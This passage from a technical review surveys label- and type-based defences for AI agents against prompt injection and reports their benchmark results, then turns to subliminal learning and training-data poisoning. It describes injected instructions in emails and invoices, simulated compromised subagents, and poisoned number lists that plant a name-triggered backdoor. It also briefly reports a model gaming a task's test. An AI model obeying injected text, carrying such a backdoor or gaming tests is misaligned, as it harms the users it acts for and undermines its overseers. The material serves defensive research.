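The privileged model sees only the names of the variables, so an instruction hidden in the email cannot reach it. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the reply is exactly one of them before passing it on. He calls the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection.

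Even without such a mistake, the pattern protects the plan but not the values the plan uses. Girrens and Wang give an example in which an invoice contains an attacker's account number. The user asks the agent to pay the invoice, the privileged model writes the right steps, and the controller passes the attacker's number to the payment tool. Willison later welcomed CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, for addressing a flaw in the original proposal. CaMeL's privileged model writes a program, and the system tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, so it can refuse the payment for the same reason as in the trace above.

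Labels remove the need to ban a quarantined model from using tools altogether. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova let a model that has read untrusted text keep calling tools, but the labels restrict which calls succeed. Separating the planner from the reader then becomes one of several policies a programmer could choose.

### LLMbda: conversations with labels

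Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) take this furthest in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. Their LLMbda calculus is a very small programming language for agents, with precise rules for how every operation affects labels. It applies the rules while the program runs, because an agent writes new code as it goes, which no compiler could check in advance.

Conversations with a model are part of the language, and each has a label of its own. Four operations act on them:

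| Operation | Effect on the conversation | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| `send` | Adds a message | The conversation's label gains the message's label |
| `recv` | Gets the model's reply and runs it as code | The code runs with the conversation's label |
| `fork` | Works on a copy, then restores the original | The result keeps its label, and the original conversation's label is unchanged |
| `clear` | Empties the conversation | The label drops to that of the program counter |

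Under the rule for `recv`, if a conversation has the label {U, S}, any program the model writes in it runs as if inside a branch whose condition is untrusted and secret, so nothing the program computes can have a lower label. The rule doesn't depend on what the model writes, and the theorems hold however the system turns replies into code.

Willison's quarantined model is then just a short function. In informal notation:

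```
quarantine(prompt):
    fork:               # work on a copy
        clear           # remove the planner's messages
        send(prompt)    # the copy becomes {U, S}
        recv            # so does the reply
```

Suppose the planner's conversation has the label {} and the program calls `quarantine` on the email. The copy and the summary it returns both get the label {U, S}. The planner's conversation returns to {}, so the planner can keep writing code that trusted tools will accept. If the program had put the email into the main conversation instead, the payment tool would have rejected any recipient the planner chose from then on.

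Garby and colleagues show the difference with a user who asks an agent to find an email and send a reminder about a meeting. An attacker's postscript in the email asks for a cancellation. An agent that does everything in a single conversation sends the cancellation. A second agent writes its program before it sees the email and uses a quarantined model only to find the sender's address. Its email tool requires a trusted subject and body, and the agent sends the reminder. The tool accepts a recipient address labelled untrusted, so an attacker might redirect the reminder but could not rewrite it.

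Conversations can also carry implicit flows. In one example, a program tells the model that $x$ is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model that $x$ is true. Finally, it asks the model for $x$. When the secret is true, the interpreter stops the program at the second message. Labelling the conversation secret at that point instead would be accurate for that run but wouldn't prevent the leak. When the secret is false, the program sends no second message, so the conversation stays public and the model's public answer reveals the secret. Stopping the program still reveals one bit to anyone who notices, but this kind of guarantee allows that.

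### Noninterference with random answers

A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of results. They also have to allow for runs that produce no result because they loop for ever or break a rule. Suppose an agent makes a trusted decision about a payment, and an attacker can choose between three versions of an email:

| Trusted result | Email A | Email B | Email C |
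|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Don't pay | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| No result | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If every run finished, noninterference would require the columns to be identical. To allow for unfinished runs, Garby and colleagues require them to be compatible. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the probabilities of each result for two inputs that look the same to an observer who cannot see untrusted values. They are compatible if some $\omega$ satisfies

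$$\mu(r) \le \omega(r) \ \text{ and } \ \nu(r) \le \omega(r) \ \text{ for every result } r, \qquad \sum_r \omega(r) \le 1.$$

For emails A and B, the larger figures are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1. The columns are therefore compatible, meaning that both could describe the same process, with different runs failing to finish. For A and C, the larger figures are 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 1.3, so email C has changed the decision itself. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found this gave the wrong definition.

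The requirement also limits how much an attacker can achieve by making runs fail. For two compatible columns, half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, excluding "no result", is never more than the average probability of no result. For A and B, both figures are 0.15.

Garby and colleagues prove that every program in LLMbda has this property at every label, including programs that write and run other programs. The proof uses a second interpreter that skips any calculation whose label rises above what the observer can see and returns an empty value. This interpreter behaves identically on both inputs because it never uses the part that differs. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter, since skipping a calculation cannot make it hang. Its probabilities therefore serve as the $\omega$ that the definition requires.

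### Endorsement

Under these rules an agent can never let an outsider's text affect a trusted action, even if the user wants it to. Suppose an agent answers emails and puts a category such as "billing" or "general" in the subject line. A quarantined model picks the category after reading the email, so the category is untrusted and the email tool rejects it.

LLMbda has an operation called `endorse` that declares a value trusted. In this example, the program checks that the category is on a fixed list before endorsing it. With $n$ categories, the attacker can influence the subject by at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or two bits if there are four, and can't insert any other text. Endorsing the account number from the invoice would be far riskier, because the payment tool would then accept the attacker's number. Whoever writes `endorse` claims something the system does not check, as a Rust programmer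 does when writing an `unsafe` block. A reviewer can find these claims by searching for the keyword.

Endorsement removes only the letter U, so an endorsed {U, S} value becomes {S} and is still secret. Garby and colleagues prove that the secrecy guarantee survives any number of endorsements, whatever untrusted inputs an attacker supplies. This partly answers the question that Volpano and colleagues left open, although a program that endorses something still loses its general integrity guarantee. By the same theorem, the integrity guarantee survives an operation that removes only the letter S, which makes secrets public.

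An attacker might try to get the model to write `endorse` into its code. Code from an untrusted conversation runs with an untrusted program counter, and `endorse` has no effect because it cannot lower a label below the program counter's. But if the program has endorsed the attacker's text by mistake and then put it in the planner's conversation, the planner's code runs as trusted and its endorsements work. Garby and colleagues describe a restricted version of `endorse` meant to prevent one mistaken endorsement from enabling others in this way, though they don't formally define what the restriction achieves.

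### What the proofs assume

The theorems have machine-checked proofs in Lean that depend only on its three standard axioms, so none of them uses `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The interpreter that runs the agents is also written in Lean, and Garby and colleagues prove that it follows the calculus's rules. This largely avoids a common problem with verified software, where people prove one program correct but run another.

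The interpreter must still contact a real language model over the network, and it does this through Lean code marked unsafe. In the proofs, this code is an unknown function that takes the conversation so far and returns text, and the theorems hold for every such function. The language model is thus a marked component, and the guarantee does not depend on the model giving good answers.

The guarantee does depend on other things:

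- Someone has to label each source of data correctly. If `fetch_email` returned its text with the label {}, the payment in the trace would go through.
- Every tool that can do harm has to check labels. In the banking tools that Garby and colleagues wrote, the payment function requires a trusted recipient, and it also checks that the recipient is allowed to read the amount, subject and date.
- A model's reply must depend only on the conversation it receives. As in Odersky and colleagues' system, the service behind the model must not carry text from one conversation into another.
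- All data sources are inside the program. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation, because real tools and outside services change independently of the agent.

The theorems cover the results of a run but not how long it takes. They also don't cover endorsed values, and the only attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' own agent used a value that the planner's code had endorsed.

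The labels also don't show whether the model's answer is correct. The invoice summary would be labeled {U, S} even if it gave the wrong amount. Mistakes by the planner are more dangerous, because its output counts as trusted. According to Garby and colleagues, a plan without endorsements must obey the tools' policies even if an attacker fully controls the planning model. But a policy that requires a trusted recipient can still allow a payment to the wrong one. If the planner has seen only trusted text and writes a made-up account number into its program, the number gets the label {}, and the payment tool accepts it.

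## What do agents built on these type systems achieve, and at what cost?

An agent whose tools refuse every request satisfies noninterference but is useless, so researchers who build agents on labels and types count completed tasks as well as successful attacks, mostly on a benchmark called AgentDojo.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, tests agents on tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) counts 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or sending money, and 36 injection tasks, which an attacker wants the agent to do. Each attack plants an instruction in data the agent reads while doing a user task. The bank has 16 user tasks and nine injection tasks, which makes 144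 pairs.

Predefined checks then determine whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. The checks are sometimes wrong. In one travel task that Odersky and colleagues describe, the user asks for a room in hotel A, and the attacker has planted a recommendation for hotel B in hotel A's reviews. An agent that books hotel A and quotes the reviews to the user counts as compromised, because its answer mentions hotel B.

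### Labels at run time: CaMeL and FIDES

Google DeepMind's CaMeL adds labels to Willison's planner-and-reader pattern. The privileged model writes its program before the agent reads any outside data. A custom interpreter then runs the program and checks the labels against each tool's policy. The trusted base therefore includes the policies and the interpreter, which accepts only part of Python. CaMeL has no soundness proof like the one for LLMbda, and Garby and colleagues found flaws in how its interpreter tracks labels.

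Odersky and colleagues reprint the CaMeL developers' AgentDojo results for two models. One of the 1,926 attacks succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 63% and 81% of user tasks, depending on the setting. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half of them in three settings and 1.4% in travel.

A program written in advance can't easily adapt to unexpected data. FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planner choose one tool call at a time and hides only the data that would raise the label of its conversation. When a tool returns a list of emails, the planner might receive the trusted dates, with a variable name in place of each untrusted subject line and message. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or query a quarantined model about its contents. It can also open the variable, but then its conversation becomes untrusted.

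Suppose a user wants the agent to look through three emails and add any requested meeting to the calendar. FIDES can do it like this:

1. The planner fetches the emails and sees variable names.
2. A quarantined model reads them and answers yes or no: does anyone ask for a meeting?
3. The planner opens that answer.
4. If it is yes, a quarantined model puts the meeting's details into another variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

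Opening the answer in step 3 would normally block step 4. FIDES therefore records the type of a value in its label. A policy can then let the planner act on an untrusted yes or no while blocking actions based on untrusted free text. Each yes or no gives an attacker one bit of influence. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o, by now an old model. With no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent that reads everything, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, so the checks alone were enough to stop the attacks. These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo to have scored wrongly, such as an attack counted as a success although the policy had blocked the tool call. Hiding data in variables helped FIDES complete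 more tasks. Averaged over the four settings, its completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's under the same kind of checks. With o1, a reasoning model, the gap was 16 points.

FIDES assumes that the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the model are trustworthy, and that attackers can tamper only with data the tools fetch. Odersky and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that the model may be working for the attacker.

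### Capabilities in types: TACIT

In TACIT, a Scala system by Odersky and colleagues, a function's type lists the capabilities, such as open files, that the function can use. If `out` is a file, a function of type `String ->{out} Unit` takes text, returns nothing useful and may use `out`. A function of type `String -> Int` lists no capabilities, so it can calculate a number from the text but can't write a file, contact a server or print anything.

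TACIT keeps secrets in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can work on the contents only through the wrapper's `map` function, which accepts only functions with an empty list:

```scala
val key: Classified[String] = readClassified("key.txt")

key.map(text => text.length)       // accepted
key.map(text => out.write(text))   // rejected: uses `out`
```

The compiler rejects the last line, whether the agent wrote it by mistake or because an attacker told it to. The accepted line returns another classified value, so the agent still can't see the answer. If the agent prints a classified value, the user's terminal shows the contents, but the cloud model receives only `Classified(****)`.

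Types also limit how long a capability lasts. TACIT grants access to a folder for the duration of one block of code, and the compiler rejects any result that could still use the folder after the block ends. These limits depend on the compiler tracking capabilities, so agent code can't use Scala features that would bypass the tracking, such as unchecked type conversions.

Library authors can still use those features in modules marked `@assumeSafe`. The cache of earlier results, mentioned near the start as an example of such a module, looks roughly like this:

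```scala
@assumeSafe
class Remember[A, B](compute: A -> B) {
  @untrackedCaptures
  private val answers = HashMap[A, B]()

  def get(x: A): B =
    answers.getOrElseUpdate(x, compute(x))
}
```

The table `answers` changes whenever the program requests a result for a new input, and the second annotation makes the compiler ignore that change. According to Odersky and colleagues, whoever writes the code has to establish that the table holds only results of earlier calls and that `compute` always gives the same result for the same input. `private` matters as much here as it did for the growable array, because the table also stores the inputs. If other code could read the table, an agent might pass a secret to `get` inside `map` and read it from the table afterwards.

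### What TACIT achieved

For their main test, Odersky and colleagues set up a software project with a folder of secrets, including passwords for online services. They paired each of 12 user tasks with each of 10 injection attacks and added 11 prompts in which the user asks for the secrets, sometimes while posing as an administrator. They ran these 131 trials on each of two models, once with the secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text.

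With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either agent's output. Without it, 98.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trials and 91.6% of MiniMax M2.5's were free of leaks. Both of Sonnet's leaks came from users posing as someone else. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 trials where the user asked for them, but in only 3 of the 120 with injections. The models resisted nearly all the injections even without the wrapper, so the injections hardly tested the types.

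The agents completed at least as many user tasks with the wrapper as without it. Sonnet completed 99.2% with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's 83.3% is partly an artefact, because it often ran out of time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

On AgentDojo, TACIT blocked all but one of 1,926 attacks, and the exception was the false alarm about hotel B. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT did better than CaMeL in two settings and worse in two, which supports Odersky and colleagues' claim that the two systems have comparable utility. With o4-mini, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four settings, including workspace, where TACIT completed 53% and CaMeL 81%.

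They also compared agents writing typed Scala with agents making ordinary tool calls. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, three models each solved more tasks in Scala, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% in Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls, a difference of five problems. The compiler usually took less than a second, and at most 8% of the τ²-bench snippets needed another attempt. But the τ²-bench tools returned ordinary records with no `Classified` wrapper, so these results show that the models can write Scala but don't measure how much they can do when they can't read the data.

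*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, did less well. It puts a call to the model inside an ordinary Scala program, at the point where the program needs a result. The model writes code for that spot, and the compiler checks it in place. If any line fails, none of the code runs, so a rejected attempt can't leave a bank transfer half finished.

With DeepSeek's V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of τ²-bench tasks and ordinary tool calling solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as "on par", which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point gap. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA solved 29.1% and tool calling 33.2%. In one domain, the compiler rejected 89% of the weaker model's code. These tests don't contradict TACIT's earlier results, because they covered more domains and used different models with reasoning turned off. But typed code clearly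 reduces task success for some models and designs.

Eight of 1,898 AgentDojo injections succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues explain that the types confine an agent to the capabilities its developer grants, but don't stop it from misusing them. For example, an agent that needs to post Slack messages can post one that an attacker dictated.

### A program of the expected type: ELBA

ELBA, which Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova present in *Language-Based Agent Control*, does something similar with Haskell's types, which already record side effects. The developer calls a function named `agent` and the surrounding program determines what type the result must have. Here is a calculator for a public website:

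```haskell
answer :: Int
answer = agent tools ("Work this out: " ++ question)
```

The model receives the question, a list of functions it may use and the expected type, `Int` (a whole number). It replies with a Haskell program. If the program doesn't have the type `Int`, the compiler's error goes back to the model, which tries again. Suppose a visitor asks the calculator to wipe the server's disk and then multiply six by seven. A program that did this would have the type `IO Int`, where `IO` marks contact with the outside world, so the compiler would reject it. Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` function could hide the mark, but Safe Haskell prevents the agent's code from using that function.

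Most agents need to affect something, so developers define types that permit only particular effects. One of ELBA's example agents writes bibliographies. Its type lets it search DBLP, a database of computer science papers, fetch an entry and add a fetched entry to a file. Only the fetching function can create a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and only values of that type can be added to the file. The agent can freely sort and filter entries but can't make one up. Zhou and colleagues gave 100 topics to this agent and to an ordinary one with a web search tool. The ordinary agent got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while the ELBA agent got none wrong in 925.

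The agent for AgentDojo's Slack tasks uses LIO, an existing Haskell library for information flow control. LIO gives each computation a current label, raises it when the computation reads untrusted data, and checks it at run time when the computation calls a tool. The agent's program must have a type that lets it act only through LIO.

An agent can also start subagents. The compiler requires each one to match the type expected at that point, so a subagent never gains permissions that its parent lacks. Zhou and colleagues prove that adding `agent` to a typed language preserves every property that the language's types enforce. The theorem assumes that the types enforce the property and requires the whole application, not just the agent's part, to be written in that language.

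### When the model is already compromised

All four models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all 105 standard Slack attacks, both with ELBA's policy on and with it off, so the test did not show whether the policy improves security. Models may not keep resisting such attacks, because attackers adapt. *Language-Based Agent Control* cites GPT-Red, an automated attacker from OpenAI that consistently got around the defences of GPT-5.5.

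The researchers therefore simulated injections that had already worked. In ELBA, subagents read all outside data, and each receives a prompt containing a task and the data. Whenever the data included the marker `TODO:`, which AgentDojo's direct attack uses, the researchers deleted the task, leaving the attacker's text as the subagent's only instruction. They ran the 105 pairs seven times for each model, 735 runs in all:

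| Model | Resisted, no policy | Resisted, with policy | Tasks done, no policy | Tasks done, with policy | Fall in tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 | 44% |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 | 40% |

Without the policy, between 114 and 310 injections succeeded against models that had a perfect record on the standard attacks. With it, none did. (AgentDojo scored 29 of the 2,940 protected runs as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address, which the policy allows. The researchers checked all 29 and found no violation.)

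This is much better evidence for the policy than the standard test, but it doesn't cover the worst case, where a more capable attacker controls what the subagent writes. Many injections failed even without the policy, perhaps because the subagent refused an obviously harmful order. The policy should still hold in the worst case, since the compiler and LIO check any program the same way, but that conclusion comes from the theorem, not these runs.

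Garby and colleagues found another reason why a perfect score can be weak evidence about how well labels work. Their LLMbda agent, Randori, plans before it sees outside data, which alone stops many attacks. If the user wants a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment, so an instruction in the data to pay the attacker can't trigger one. They judged that planning first was enough to stop the attack in 97 of the 144 banking pairs. In the other 47, the plan contains steps that an attack could exploit, so the labels have to stop it. TACIT and ELBA let agents keep planning after reading outside data, so Garby and colleagues argue that those systems rely on their checks in every pair.

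Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, which tested each of the 144 pairs three times with each of three models. Both failures came from the same pair, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file and the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's planner had endorsed the file's contents because it couldn't do the task otherwise. When Garby and colleagues removed the planner's ability to endorse, the attack failed, but the agent also couldn't complete the task when the file was genuine. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and classified it as outside what their system is meant to prevent. A rule based on where data came from can't distinguish the real bill from the false one, because both come from the same file.

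### What the checks cost

Running the same agent with its checks off and then on, with no attacker present, shows the drawbacks of the checks most clearly. The figures below for the basic agent and FIDES come from Costa and colleagues, those for CaMeL in the bank and for Randori come from Garby and colleagues, and those for CaMeL in Slack and for ELBA come from *Language-Based Agent Control*.

| Agent | Setting | Model | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
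|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | Bank | GPT-4o | 99% | 38% |
| FIDES | Bank | GPT-4o | 65% | 53% |
| CaMeL | Bank | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% |
| Randori | Bank | GPT-5.2 | (always on) | 75% |
| Basic agent | Slack | GPT-4o | 93% | 20% |
| FIDES | Slack | GPT-4o | 64% | 48% |
| CaMeL | Slack | GPT 5.4 | 81% | 24% |
| ELBA | Slack | GPT 5.4 | 76% | 48% |

Turning on CaMeL's checks reduced the number of banking tasks it completed by nearly half, and the result was almost the same with a second model, MiMo-v2.5. The samples are small. Garby and colleagues ran 16 tasks three times each, and the 95% interval for their 38% figure runs from about 11% to 64%. The Slack figures for CaMeL and ELBA come from 21 tasks. The rows also use different models and policies, so they are better evidence that the checks greatly reduce task completion than they are for any ranking of the systems.

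Randori, the apparent exception, implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner can endorse data that CaMeL's checks would block. Without endorsement, its score with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 63%. Some of its advantage therefore comes from allowing such endorsements, including the one behind both successful attacks.

When Costa and colleagues reviewed the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o, they found that the policy was meant to stop most of them. Many of the banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a rule against obeying untrusted text forbids. AgentDojo counts such a refusal as a failure. Other failures were ordinary mistakes, such as mixing up variable names, and a better model made fewer of them. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1.

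The systems also take extra time to run and engineering work to build. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL on AgentDojo, mainly because its agents call the model again after reading data. When an agent retries after an error, the error message may contain untrusted data, which would make the next plan untrusted too. Randori avoids this by practising on an invented bank account until its program works, and only then running it on the real one. TACIT needed about 1,000 lines of shared Scala code, plus a few hundred for each τ²-bench domain, and whoever writes the shared code has to understand an experimental feature of Scala.

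### Wrong answers

The attack tests measure leaks and unauthorised actions but not wrong answers. In FIDES, a malicious email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the policy may let the agent send it because the user decided to send a summary.

In another case, from the banking tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions as untrusted, so the planner never read them. It saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo scored the task as completed. The policy had worked as intended, since no untrusted text had influenced the planner, but the agent had made the decision without the information it most needed.

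Types can sometimes prevent wrong answers too, when a trusted source contains the right ones. In ELBA's bibliographies, for example, the types guarantee that each entry is a real DBLP record, but not that it is relevant to the topic.

### Who vouches for what

The agent's own code needs no reviewer in TACIT or ELBA, because the compiler checks it. People still have to vouch for the parts around it:

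| System | Parts that the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|
| CaMeL | A custom interpreter; source labels and tool policies |
| FIDES | The code that tracks and checks labels; source labels and tool policies; honest user messages and tool descriptions |
| TACIT | The Scala compiler and runtime; the capability library; every `@assumeSafe` module; the local model, if it reads secrets |
| ELBA | The Haskell compiler; the LIO library; the types and labels on each tool |
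| Randori | Lean; source labels and tool checks; each endorsement in a plan |

LIO and the core of Scala's system for tracking capabilities both have soundness proofs. But according to Odersky and colleagues, nobody has yet proved that the restricted Scala that agents write provides all its guarantees. They cite RustBelt as a model for a proof that would also cover the `@assumeSafe` modules.

None of these evaluations reports a search for holes in the Scala or Haskell compiler. Their attackers wrote persuasive text and, in some TACIT trials, supplied ready-made Scala code that tried to read the secret files directly. A hostile model could also look for a program that the compiler wrongly accepts, like the five-line program that reads released memory in Rust. It would get many attempts, because TACIT, LACUNA and ELBA all return the compiler's error messages and let the model try again.

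## Can influence pass between models through training data?

LLMbda, FIDES and CaMeL attach labels to values in a running program. Suppose a company fine-tunes its next model on 10,000 of its assistant's saved invoice summaries, all labelled {U, S}. This further training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and any weight may come to depend on any summary. The new weights carry no labels. If another agent uses the new model as its planner and gives it only trusted text, the agent will label the planner's output {}, even though strangers' emails influenced the planner's training.

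This is consistent with the noninterference theorems, because they compare runs of the same model on different inputs, and here an outsider's text has changed the model.

Before training, searching the summaries for anything harmful works only if the harmful influence is visible in the text.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. A teacher model with some trait generates text unrelated to it, and a student model trained on that text acquires the trait. The researchers tested preferences for animals and a tendency towards harmful behaviour, using number lists, computer code or step-by-step reasoning generated by the teachers.

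Using models that anyone can download, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment and extended it:

1. They instructed the teacher to love a particular animal, actor or politician.
2. They asked it to continue lists of numbers and collected 30,000 replies.
3. A program discarded every reply that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
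4. They fine-tuned a student on these lists. The student started as a copy of the teacher's model, without the instruction.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal, actor or politician. For comparison, they asked a control student, whose lists came from a model with no such instruction.

With Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student, the control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. When the teacher was instructed to love Trump, the student mentioned him in about 78%. The lists contained only numbers, so a person reading them would have found nothing to remove. A statistical test for telling panda lists from control lists scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

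The effect varied by animal and by model. Students trained on lists from teachers that preferred dogs, elephants or tigers named their teacher's animal less often than the control student did. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

Other experiments used more realistic text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students were trained on faithful paraphrases. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Abilities can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher given extra training in counting letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student trained on those answers became better at counting letters. The teacher and student were both copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters.

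### Why shared weights matter

Cloud, Le and colleagues found that the effect largely requires teacher and student to start from the same weights, and proved a theorem that helps explain this. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after a small change that gave it the trait. Let $J$ be the table of derivatives showing how each output on the training prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

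$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and it points at least partly towards that change whenever the change affects the outputs, even if the outputs are only numbers. The same weights also produce the student's answers about animals, so the student can acquire the preference too. If the student starts from different weights, most of the difference between its outputs and the teacher's is unrelated to $\Delta$, and the product is not guaranteed to be positive.

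The theorem covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that it doesn't ensure later steps go in the same direction. The theorem also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, but in many experiments the teacher is only given a different instruction.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for that case. They found that the instruction acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's intermediate calculations. Training on the teacher's output makes the student add a similar vector to its own. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, which would explain why the effect rarely passes from one to another.

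Influence does sometimes pass through training data between models with different base models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training two students on the same million lists of numbers, written by a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. The student based on Meta's Llama named them in only a few percent, but before training it had not named them once in 1,000 answers. Each setting had only one run, though smaller repeats showed the same gap. Using a different base model is therefore a useful precaution, but it does not completely prevent the influence.

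### How fragile is the effect?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called rank determines the addition's size. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training changed all the weights.

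The effect also depended on the surrounding text. One student model, trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt but in only 13.0% with an empty prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. This makes accidental transmission somewhat less worrying, but the wolf result also means that a safety test with the wrong prompt could miss a trait that appears in use.

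The claim about full fine-tuning is not settled. In a related experiment on Gemma, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) found that students did acquire a trait when training changed all the weights, although in most runs it faded as training continued. They did not test larger models this way, or test pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns from most of its text.

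### Harmless data that becomes harmful in a mixture

Clarke and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when developers mix data from several sources. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue number lists for a user called Michael. These lists contained no German, but they were the poisoned data. The clean data were similar lists that the same model wrote for other users without the instruction. After training, they asked the students ordinary questions that mentioned Michael:

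| Training data | Replies in German |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same lists, with as many training steps as the mixture below | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72.0% |

The student trained on the mixture never answered in German when the question named a different person or no one. It had learned a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger), and adding clean data had made the backdoor work.

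Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the student cannot tell which of them goes with German. It mostly links German to the number task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, so the link moves to the name. In their simple statistical model, the share of the trait that transfers is

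$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a share of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. Unrelated clean data leave it at 3%, and in the experiment general instructions did indeed produce no German. The formula doesn't cover everything, because Gemma learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data at all.

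The effect extends to harmful behaviour, though the measured change was smaller. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model gaming the test for a task, each with a prompt asking for this. A student trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt. When these examples made up 20% of the data and the rest was the student's own ordinary answers, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal prompt it was 4.5%, about the same as before training.

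A company that tests each batch of training data separately could therefore approve every batch and still train a backdoor into its model. Spera's two agents pose the same problem, and nobody knows how to show that a batch of data is safe in every possible mixture. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic also found that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, October 2026).

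### Separate modules for separate data

If nobody can judge data by reading them, developers can try to limit which parts of a model the data affect. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for organisations whose employees are allowed to see different documents. Developers start with a language model trained on public text, which they leave unchanged. For each group of documents with its own access rights, they train a small module on that group alone. For each request, the system picks at most a few relevant modules from those the employee may use and combines their outputs.

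The same restriction must apply to the part that picks the modules. Designers usually train this part on all the data, so its choices could reveal something about forbidden documents. Tiwari and colleagues' version compares the request only with groups the employee may see.

Their guarantee is a form of noninterference. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that agree on every group in an employee's access policy $a$, and let $M_D$ be the model trained on $D$. Then for every request $x$,

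$$M_D(a, x) = M_{D'}(a, x).$$

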